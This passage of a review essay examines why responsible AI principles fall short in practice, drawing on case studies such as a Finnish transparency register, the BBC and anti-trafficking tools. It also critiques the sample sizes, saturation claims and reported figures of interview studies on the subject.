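Ruster and Davis are right that the many tools haven't solved the problem, but it's less clear that the gap metaphor is why there are so many. Companies may choose toolkits because they are cheap. Ruster cites a study of the 1,000 largest American firms in 1994, which found that most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes but varied greatly in how far they implemented them. That was long before anyone wanted to bridge a gap in AI ethics. People can also use the metaphor without recommending more toolkits. Schiff and colleagues put "Closing the Gap" in their title, yet they listed the excess of tools as a cause of the gap and recommended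 that technical and non-technical staff work in the same teams.

The three startups may also be a favourable case, because the same few people can write a small company's principles and build its product. Principles and practice are organisationally separate in a company with 100,000 employees where one department publishes the principles and another trains the models.

Some critics keep the word "gap" but object to how people use it. According to a review by Hankins, Herzog and Blank (2024) criticise demands to bridge the gap in order to achieve some other goal. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap*, they want developers and others with relevant knowledge to work out together what a principle means in a given setting, supported by shared platforms.

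### How transparency became a register

A principle can also change while people are sincerely trying to apply it. *The Narrowing of Values* (Moats, 2025) describes long-term fieldwork by Moats and Sonja Trifuljesko with an AI ethics startup in Finland. The startup wanted to put principles into practice for the city governments of Helsinki and Amsterdam. It began with several principles, including fairness, and settled on transparency because it thought this would make the others possible.

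The startup then had to decide what transparency would involve. It chose a public register in which developers would disclose the risks of their models, their privacy measures and other details. Developers, city officials and members of the public helped refine the list of disclosures. Finally, the startup designed different levels of detail for casual visitors, journalists and developers.

By the end, transparency had come to mean that developers reported on themselves. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because the register depended on the cooperation of cities and developers, and the startup had limited power to make companies disclose information. Moats calls this process "narrowing". He cites Busuioc, Curtin and Almada's argument that transparency once meant opening an organisation's records to outsiders, but now means explaining how a model reaches its decisions.

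Moats thinks some narrowing is unavoidable, because no project can do everything a principle might suggest. He proposes judging the whole process, including whether an organisation can reverse the narrowing and whether it responds when outsiders complain. If residents of Helsinki complained that the register left out what a system cost or who had lobbied for it, the city could add those fields or explain why it wouldn't.

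The job market may show a similar change on a larger scale. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig reports that ethics roles, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of responsible technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs focused on compliance came to dominate. That would fit "responsible" narrowing to mean "compliant". These figures are shares, so the number of ethics jobs could have held steady if responsible technology jobs overall had grown about sevenfold.

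### One concern, four moments

Do-Ngoc and Carmel give the most detailed account of how principles are applied in practice. Their 14 interviewees built or governed AI systems for combating human trafficking. Some systems search online data for signs of exploitation, some rate the risk of forced labour among a company's suppliers, and others support possible victims. Everyone in the field wants to reduce exploitation, so the differences between them are unlikely to come from a lack of commitment.

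Two of the practitioners interviewed could have signed the same privacy principle, but they treated privacy very differently. N, who worked for a non-profit with a support chatbot, assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no accounts, didn't collect IP addresses and reset itself after two hours without activity. E, who developed investigative technology at a private company, wanted to link as many sources of data as possible. E took care to protect the data but thought that privacy didn't apply where people were being exploited.

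Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute such differences to what each profession considers good work and what it considers harm. N most feared exposing a victim, while E most feared overlooking one. They also identify four steps at which a concern can be lost. Someone has to notice it, judge it important, act on it, and get it built into the system or its rules. They call the last step materialisation.

K, an academic who built tools for police and border agencies, had a concern that passed through the first three moments. K perceived that if a system gives priority only to women and children, "men can never have high vulnerability". For example, a man forced to work by a fishing company would get a low score no matter how badly the company had treated him. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K noticed problems like this partly because K had worked in both academia and law enforcement.

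K also judged the problem serious enough to challenge the usual categories. Elsewhere in the interview, K accepted that protecting human rights could justify limits on what investigators could find out. K then proposed a stronger humanitarian element in security work and a model of vulnerability centred on protection. But few people adopted the model, so the concern was lost at materialisation, and ethics training for K would not have changed that.

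Other concerns disappeared earlier, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest a different remedy for each moment.

| Moment | How a concern is lost | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | A, an investigator, had almost nothing to say about racial profiling | Involve other professions and affected people in defining the problem |
| Judgement | Another aim outweighs it | H, who worked on supply-chain risk, said revenue had to come first | Record the trade-off, who made it and why |
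| Action | People lack the means, or leave it to others | D's fellowship provided no resources for working with future users | Provide time and authority, and clarify responsibilities |
| Materialisation | The feature is narrowed, unused or abandoned | F saw organisations stop using tools after staff left | Give somebody the duty and budget to maintain it |

One of B's concerns persisted through all four moments. B's team at a research institute was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so they could distinguish workers with similar names. The team left photographs out because it decided they could put workers at too much risk. The tool continued after a move to another institution, but the team keeps adapting it for new countries, so its original commitments could still change. An auditor could easily miss the decision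 to exclude photographs, because an inventory of the tool's data would not list any.

The evidence is weakest for perception. When the interviewers asked A whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel take this as a sign that A's profession offered no ready way to think about the issue. A may equally have understood the question and not wanted to discuss it with a stranger. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also relied on what participants told them and did not watch the systems in use. The police and border agencies might have had their own reasons for not adopting K's model.

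### What remains of the commercial explanation?

Pressure to launch products and earn money explains much of what ethics workers at technology companies have reported. It should explain less at the BBC, the British public broadcaster, which is funded by a licence fee. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 people there between September and December 2023, including data scientists, designers, editors and lawyers. The interviews covered the principles of transparency and explainability, mostly in relation to systems that recommend programmes.

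There was little rush to launch. Interviewees described a cautious organisation that put accuracy before speed and required approval from several departments. Data scientists kept "decision logs" that other teams could check. One interviewee thought that needing so many approvals forced people to be open about their decisions.

Interviewees also had complaints that are common in technology companies. Some colleagues thought about explainability only once they had a prototype. Staff had too little time to tell each other how they were using AI. Interviewees disagreed about who was responsible for transparency, and one said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". They variously named the editorial policy staff, the responsible AI team and the legal department.

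The departments also wanted different things from the same two principles. Editors wanted recommendations to meet journalistic standards, and one recalled the system recommending a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a documentary on eating disorders. Data scientists wanted to understand and improve their algorithms, designers worked on labels to show viewers why they were seeing a programme, and lawyers wanted documents that showed compliance. A label could explain why the system recommended the liposuction programme without resolving the editor's concern.

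Unclear responsibility and late attention to ethics can arise without a profit motive. They may come from size and specialisation, which the BBC shares with large companies. Commercial pressure still best explains cases where people override a known concern to meet a launch date or revenue target. Commercial interests also affected the BBC indirectly, when a large technology company refused to disclose how a tool it supplied worked. Non-profits can face similar pressure. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees remarked that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor, not the person it is meant to help.

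Organisations with a public purpose still have to work out what they owe the public. In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2026) warn of the dangers of invoking public values without specifying what they are and how to realise them. At the BBC, one interviewee called trust "our lifeblood" and wanted to be as transparent as possible, while a data scientist thought most viewers didn't care about such statements and just wanted the programme.

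Cools recommends the BBC's new governance framework, with its committees, questionnaires and mandatory training, as a model for other organisations. But the BBC introduced it in January 2024, the month after the interviews ended, so staff were describing what they hoped it would do.

### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

| Question | Failure of implementation | Misleading metaphor | Principles remade in use |
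|---|---|---|---|
| What will another toolkit achieve? | Progress, if it suits the work | Little, because it repeats the same mistake | It will favour one reading of the principle |
| What happens to the principle during a project? | It stays the same | It changes along with the practice | People reinterpret it, often more narrowly |
| What will two well-resourced teams do with the same principle? | Much the same thing | It depends on their circumstances | Different things, if their professions differ |

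The evidence on the first question is poor because researchers have rarely measured whether tools change what teams build. Deng and colleagues found a shortage of suitable tools, which is consistent with the implementation account but doesn't prove that suitable tools would be enough to close the gap.

The evidence from the three startups and the Finnish register supports the newer accounts on the second question. But in both studies, the researchers observed people who were still working out their principles. The older accounts may better describe a bank that adopted its principles five years ago and hasn't looked at them since.

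The third question separates the accounts most clearly, and the evidence is mixed. N and E each had a working system and a sincere purpose, but they treated privacy in nearly opposite ways, and more money would probably have widened the difference. B and D, however, had much the same goal of developing their tools with the people who would use them. B's institute gave the team time for this, but D's fellowship didn't. D lost motivation and the prototype remained unfinished, as the implementation account would predict.

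Profession doesn't explain everything. K and E both worked on tools for investigators but disagreed about identifying individuals, which K considered far riskier than finding general patterns. Most likely, the implementation account is right about people who know what they want to do but lack the means, and the third account is right about people who have the means but disagree about what the principle requires. The argument about metaphors is a useful warning against buying another toolkit by default, but it's the least convincing explanation of why practice falls short.

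### Holding organisations to their promises

Even if principles change in use, people outside an organisation need a way to say when it has failed to keep them. In October 2023, New York City published an AI plan that committed it to accountability, fairness and transparency. By early 2024, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recounts, a city chatbot was giving small-business owners misleading advice. A shop owner who followed that advice could see that the city had fallen short, even without knowing how principles evolve.

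Organisations can also look for such failures themselves. *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (2021) describes a "gap analysis", which links each of an organisation's principles to questions in a risk survey and uses the answers to show how well the organisation is meeting those principles. The result depends on which questions someone links to each principle. In the loan example, the bank's original model does perfectly if the bank links "fairness" to a question about true positive rates, but fails if the question is about approval rates.

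Another problem is that an organisation can close a gap by narrowing its promise instead of improving its practice. If a city once promised openness but now means only that it keeps a register, it can report complete success as soon as every entry is filled in. Similarly, outsiders couldn't tell whether the startup that rewrote its promise about data had learned something or backed down unless it kept the old wording and explained the change.

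The measure is therefore most useful when the promise is specific and dated, and when the people it was made to can dispute the organisation's interpretation of it. Critics of the bridge metaphor needn't object to this. Ruster's own review cites a 2024 study which found that large global firms rarely put their responsible AI principles into practice on a large scale, a finding that required comparing the principles with the practice.

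## How much can small and narrow samples show?

Most evidence about responsible AI in companies comes from studies that each interviewed a few dozen people willing to talk about their work. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 of the more than 150 people they contacted. Those who declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice may have had the most to tell, since companies use such agreements to protect what they least want published. Others may have declined because they had nothing interesting to report.

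Suppose 20 of the 25 interviewees, or 80%, say that senior managers didn't support them. The share among all 150 people would be 13% if none of the other 125 agreed, and 97% if all of them did. The true share is surely less extreme than either figure, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range.

### Who is missing

Ali and colleagues found some candidates through earlier interviewees and others through LinkedIn, which suggests people similar to those a user has already looked up. Both methods tend to reach people in the same professional circles. Of the 25 people interviewed, 24 had graduate degrees.

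Sanderson and colleagues recruited inside CSIRO, where they worked. This made access easier, but it meant that everyone they interviewed had the same employer. Twelve of the 21 interviewees led a team or group and only one was a postgraduate student, so we learn little about how junior staff see projects. The researchers wanted to include Indigenous viewpoints, but they didn't ask about ethnic background and nobody volunteered it, so they can't tell whether any of the people who discussed Indigenous data were Indigenous.

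People who label training data are largely missing too, although models learn from their decisions. Deng and colleagues left out studies that covered only crowdworkers, so their review mostly describes labellers from the point of view of the companies that use their work. Practitioners in the reviewed studies said labellers often lacked the training to notice fairness problems. Labellers themselves might say that they notice the problems but have no time to report them, or nobody to report them to.

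Cost and access help explain why samples stay small. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with human participants, followed by lack of funding and lack of participants. One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a $300,000 study involving neuroscience. Another estimated that a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. Interviews are much cheaper than the $300,000 study, but they also depend on busy people giving up their time.

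The research also draws its participants largely from a few countries. According to Deng and colleagues, 130 of their 161 papers include participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine from Asia.

The same review later gives the American share as 38.42% and the British share as 14.21%, which doesn't fit the figure of 130 papers. Neither percentage matches a whole number of papers out of 161, but they match 73 and 27 out of 190. The review counts 73 papers by US-based authors and about 27 by UK-based authors. The lower percentages therefore probably describe where the authors worked, with some papers counted under several countries. If so, 130 is the right figure for participants.

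Any claim about practitioners in Asia rests on only nine papers. Deng and colleagues cite six studies to show that many technically trained practitioners there were enthusiastic about technology and played down responsible AI. In one of these, from 2023, Di Di compared practitioners in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese practitioners hoped it would reduce income differences between regions. Deng and colleagues treat this as a sign of low awareness in China, but the Chinese practitioners may have been aware of a different injustice, since a gap between rich and poor regions is also a question of fairness.

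### What 21 interviews could show at best

Suppose the 21 CSIRO interviewees had been a random sample of all AI practitioners, and that 10% of practitioners would raise a certain issue in an interview. Each interviewee would then have a 90% chance of not raising it, and the chance that none of the 21 would raise it is 0.9^21, or about 11%.

The table gives the same calculation for other cases. It includes seven interviews because Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) held seven for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*.

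| Share of practitioners who would raise the issue | Missed by 7 interviews | Missed by 12 | Missed by 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| 10% | 48% | 28% | 11% |
| 5% | 70% | 54% | 34% |

Twenty-one random interviews would therefore almost always pick up a common issue but often miss a rare one. If there were ten unrelated issues, each known to 5% of practitioners, the interviews would miss three or four of them on average, and the chance of hearing about all ten would be less than 2%. A rare issue can also be serious, such as a fault that only the few people working on medical devices see.

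Counts from small samples are also imprecise. Fairness came up in 10 of the 21 CSIRO interviews, or 48%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the population shares reasonably compatible with such a count, runs from about 28% to 68%, so fairness might come up with fewer than a third of practitioners or with two-thirds of them.

Reliability came up in 19 interviews, which gives an interval of 71% to 97%. Human-centred values came up in three, which gives 5% to 35%. A random sample of 21 could therefore tell a very common topic from an uncommon one, even though it couldn't rank the topics in the middle.

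### Twenty-one people with one employer

These calculations assume that each interview is independent, but colleagues share managers, rules and training. The intraclass correlation measures how similar colleagues' answers are. It is 0 if their answers are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if everyone in an organisation gives the same answer.

If the correlation between colleagues' answers is 0.3, the 21 people from one employer provide as much information as three independent people, since 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.3) = 3. Interviewing more colleagues would hardly help, because even 100 people from that employer would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. Three people from each of seven employers would be equivalent to about 13, for the same number of interviews.

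The value of 0.3 is an assumption. At 0.1, the 21 interviewees would provide as much information as seven independent people. The correction applies to claims about practitioners in general but not to claims about CSIRO, since all 21 interviewees come from there.

An extreme case shows why the number of employers matters. Suppose one organisation in ten has a particular issue, and everyone who works there knows about it. A researcher who picks one organisation at random and interviews 21 people there has a 90% chance of missing the issue. If the researcher instead interviews one person at each of 21 randomly chosen organisations, the chance falls to 11%.

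All these figures make the real studies look more reliable than they are, because the participants volunteered or came through personal contacts rather than being chosen at random. Adding more volunteers may only make the results more precise about people who volunteer, whereas a larger random sample would make them more precise about practitioners in general.

### Repeats and errors

The CSIRO interviews have also produced at least three papers, which clearly draw on the same 21 people. In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) report 21 interviews held from February to April 2021, with the same median length, mix of job titles and count for every principle as in the main paper by Sanderson and colleagues. The remark about checking data until no frame had a person in it appears under interviewee P13 in the paper by Lu and colleagues and under X13 in the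 2022 companion paper.

Researchers often write several papers from one set of interviews, which is fine unless somebody counts each paper as new evidence. Deng and colleagues list the paper by Lu and colleagues and the main CSIRO paper separately in their references. Balayn and colleagues also published two reports on the same 71 interviews about language models. When more than 120 papers mention the same obstacle, probably somewhat fewer separate groups of people described it.

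The figures that Deng and colleagues give for the size of interview studies can't all be right. They report an average of 27 participants, a range of 12 to 55, and a standard deviation of 25.79, but with that average and range, the standard deviation can't be more than about 20.5. The range is probably wrong, because their review also cites Balayn and colleagues, who interviewed 71 people. If the average and standard deviation are right, a few large studies pull up the average, and the typical study has fewer than 27 participants.

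The South American study has a similar error. De Morais Leça and colleagues report interviewing 22 people for 23 to 42 minutes each and receiving written answers from three more. Even at 23 minutes each, the interviews would total nearly eight and a half hours, but the researchers report only 4 hours and 49 minutes of audio. Such errors don't make the findings false, but they are a reason to check a number before repeating it.

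### When is it safe to stop?

Researchers often defend a small sample by reporting that they reached saturation, but they disagree about how many interviews this takes. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) covers 427 software engineering papers from 2016 to 2025 that used interviews, with an average of about 17 participants. It also collects advice on sample size from other fields.

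| Situation | Suggested or observed number of interviews |
|---|---|
| Participants who are much alike | 6 to 8, or up to 12 |
| Hearing every topic ("code saturation") | About 9 |
| Understanding what each topic means to people ("meaning saturation") | 16 to 24 |
| A common stopping rule | 10, then 3 in a row with no new themes |
| Building a theory from the interviews | 20 to 30 |
| Finding themes that hold across cultures | 20 to 40 |

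How many interviews are enough depends partly on the study's aim. After nine interviews, a researcher may have heard that documentation is a problem. It may take another ten to learn that engineers mean notes for the next developer, while lawyers mean evidence for a regulator. Twenty-one interviews are plenty for identifying problems and about right for understanding what people mean by them, but few for comparing countries.

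The stopping rule, three interviews in a row with nothing new, is weak evidence that no themes remain. If 10% of people would mention a remaining theme, three interviews in a row will miss it 73% of the time.

Researchers can also stop hearing new answers before they have covered all the issues. De Morais Leça and colleagues reported saturation even though none of their 25 participants had directly mentioned privacy. Chance can't explain its absence. If half the company's staff would bring up privacy in any interview about their work, the probability that 25 independent interviews would all miss it is about 1 in 33 million. The study's focus on bias is a likelier reason, and more interviews with the same questions would probably have confirmed the saturation and still missed privacy.

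Murali Rani and colleagues reported saturation by their seventh interview. They wanted to know, among other things, how newer jobs such as data engineer affect decisions about responsible AI. They recruited the seven participants through their own industry contacts, and the group included one data engineering consultant, one machine-learning engineer and one product manager. Only three of the seven listed AI as part of their main expertise. With only one person from a profession, a researcher can't tell whether that person's views are typical of it.

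The researchers also surveyed 51 people and then asked four industry experts about the findings. The survey was a useful check, although they again recruited through contacts and online forums. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence, because it is easy to agree with a finding that somebody has just presented.

Interview studies shouldn't have to meet a fixed minimum number of participants. De Souza Santos and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes dismiss these studies for having too few, even when few suitable people exist. If only ten people in a country do a certain job, ten interviews cover all of them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's 14 interviewees came from a small field, so they may represent it better than 21 scientists represent everyone who builds AI.

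De Souza Santos and colleagues also used a small sample, examining 14 of the 427 papers for their preliminary look at how researchers justify sample sizes. In many of the 14, the justification was implicit or depended on the setting, but the other 413 could differ.

### Do interviews need to measure how common something is?

Many interview researchers would object to most of these calculations. They want to learn how something happens and what it means to the people involved, which may not require a random sample. An interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues complained about the field's obsession with scale and said "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the researcher asks the right questions and works carefully.

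One reliable account is enough to establish that something can happen. For example, an engineer told Widder and Nafus that a client's tracking system would have recorded garment workers' breaks as time spent doing nothing. Anyone building a similar system can now look for the same problem, even without knowing how common it is.

Researchers who say they aren't measuring how common something is often write as though they were. De Morais Leça and colleagues state that practitioners "frequently address fairness, inclusiveness, and reliability", but later acknowledge that their findings don't generalise statistically. Lu and colleagues conclude from the CSIRO interviews that the "current practice" is to assess ethical risk once and then forget about it. The interviewee they quote described a lengthy privacy assessment. The researchers themselves inferred that the team never returned to it, and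 they apply that inference to practice generally.

Explanations of how something happens also need variety in the sample. If every interviewee can call a privacy officer, none of them can describe what happens to a team without one. Interviewing 100 more people at the same organisation wouldn't help, but interviewing even three people at an organisation without a privacy officer might.

People can also be wrong about causes. A data scientist may blame a launch date for a skipped fairness test when the team would have skipped it anyway because nobody knew how to run one. The interview is good evidence that the data scientist believed the launch date was the reason.

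De Morais Leça and colleagues claim only that their results are transferable to similar settings. To help readers judge this, they describe the company, which has over 1,200 employees and clients in finance, telecommunications and government. But it is hard to know which similarities matter. If the teams cared about bias because of a particular client, the results may not transfer even to another software company of the same size in the same city.

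### What people say and what they do

Even with a perfect sample, researchers can learn only what participants are willing and able to say. At CSIRO, three interviewers from the agency jointly questioned each participant. They had no earlier contact with the participants, which helps, but few people would want to appear careless in front of three colleagues asking about ethics. Social desirability bias would make practice there look better than it was.

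The bias can also make practice look worse. Ethics workers who blame senior managers for a failed project are protecting their own reputations, and a former employee may have a grievance. An admission that makes the speaker look bad, such as an engineer saying "we never tested it", is usually more believable than self-praise or blaming others, because the speaker gains little from it.

A more basic limit is that people can't report what they never noticed. In an ethnography, a researcher spends a long time with a group and records what its members do as well as what they say. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied a large American e-commerce and media company that they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes.

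According to Deng and colleagues, Passi and Barocas observed that fairness was often neglected while people were deciding what problem to solve. This is hard to discover from interviews alone, because if nobody in a meeting asks whom a prediction might harm, nobody will later remember the omission, but an observer can record it.

The study describes one employer in great depth, but the core data science team had only eight to eleven members, including the researcher. The researcher also led two projects there, which could have affected how colleagues behaved and what the researcher noticed. The paper doesn't report on those projects, which avoids the most obvious conflict. The fieldwork is now nine years old and took place before many companies had staff dedicated to responsible AI.

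Other observers have reported similar neglect. Deng and colleagues cite an ethnography of hiring algorithms by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2020) as evidence that early teams reacted to reports of bias instead of looking for it themselves. The 2023 observations by Nahar and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this. These studies cover very few organisations, but the researchers did not have to rely only on what practitioners told them.

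Researchers can also give practitioners a task and see what they notice. In a 2021 paper, Karen Boyd reported that datasheets, which describe how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for, helped machine-learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. This kind of study tests whether datasheets are useful more directly than asking engineers for their opinion, but it doesn't show that they would read a datasheet at work or delay a project because of what they read.

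A much larger survey doesn't solve the problem of self-report. In 2024 Jacques Bughin published a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives at large firms in the United States and Europe. With a random sample of 1,000, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But if executives wrongly believe that teams follow a policy, their answers will overstate compliance however large the sample is.

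Deng and colleagues report that the executives broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies. They also found that organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because these didn't match the stages of building a system. The second result is more convincing, since executives have little reason to exaggerate their difficulties. It also agrees with what engineers say in interviews, even though the two groups have different reasons to misreport.

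### Who employs the researchers?

About 20% of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed have at least one author with an industry affiliation. Besides the Microsoft, ServiceNow and eBay authors mentioned earlier, one of the four researchers on Ali and colleagues' study worked at Google Research.

A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust, and that people trust the companies' research too readily. Other interviewees also questioned the rigour and neutrality of company research. An employer may influence a study without changing any result, for example by deciding which teams a researcher can meet or which questions to fund.

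Company researchers can often reach people and data that outsiders can't. Passi and Barocas could observe DataVector so closely because one of them worked there. Excluding research by people with ties to the companies they study would remove some of the best evidence about what happens inside those companies.

It makes more sense to look at which results would suit the employer. Ali and colleagues reported that technology companies often left ethics workers without authority, which reflects badly on the industry. A claim that a company's own toolkit is now widely used deserves more checking. Because researchers usually hide the names of the companies they study, readers often can't tell whether an author's employer was among them.

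University researchers have interests too. A paper about a serious problem is easier to publish than one about a team that handled everything well, and a researcher who depends on a company for access may not want to offend it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to follow-up interviews were probably already interested in research with human participants, so even this study of research methods has a selection problem.

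### A short test for any such study

A reader can check most interview studies with a few questions, applied here to the claim by de Morais Leça and colleagues that practitioners pay less attention to transparency than to fairness.

| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Is the claim that something happens, how often it happens, or why? | How often |
| Who could have taken part? | People on four projects at one company, depending on their availability and contracts |
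| How many separate organisations does the evidence come from? | One |
| What did the interviewers ask about? | Bias, fairness and preventing discrimination, among other things |
| Did anyone check the answers against what people did? | The researchers describe no observation of the teams at work |
| Do the published numbers agree with each other? | The total length of the recordings doesn't fit the length of the interviews |

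The interviews show that at least one participant found testing "very complicated" because it was hard to know how the model would respond. They are too weak to support a comparison between fairness and transparency across the software industry.
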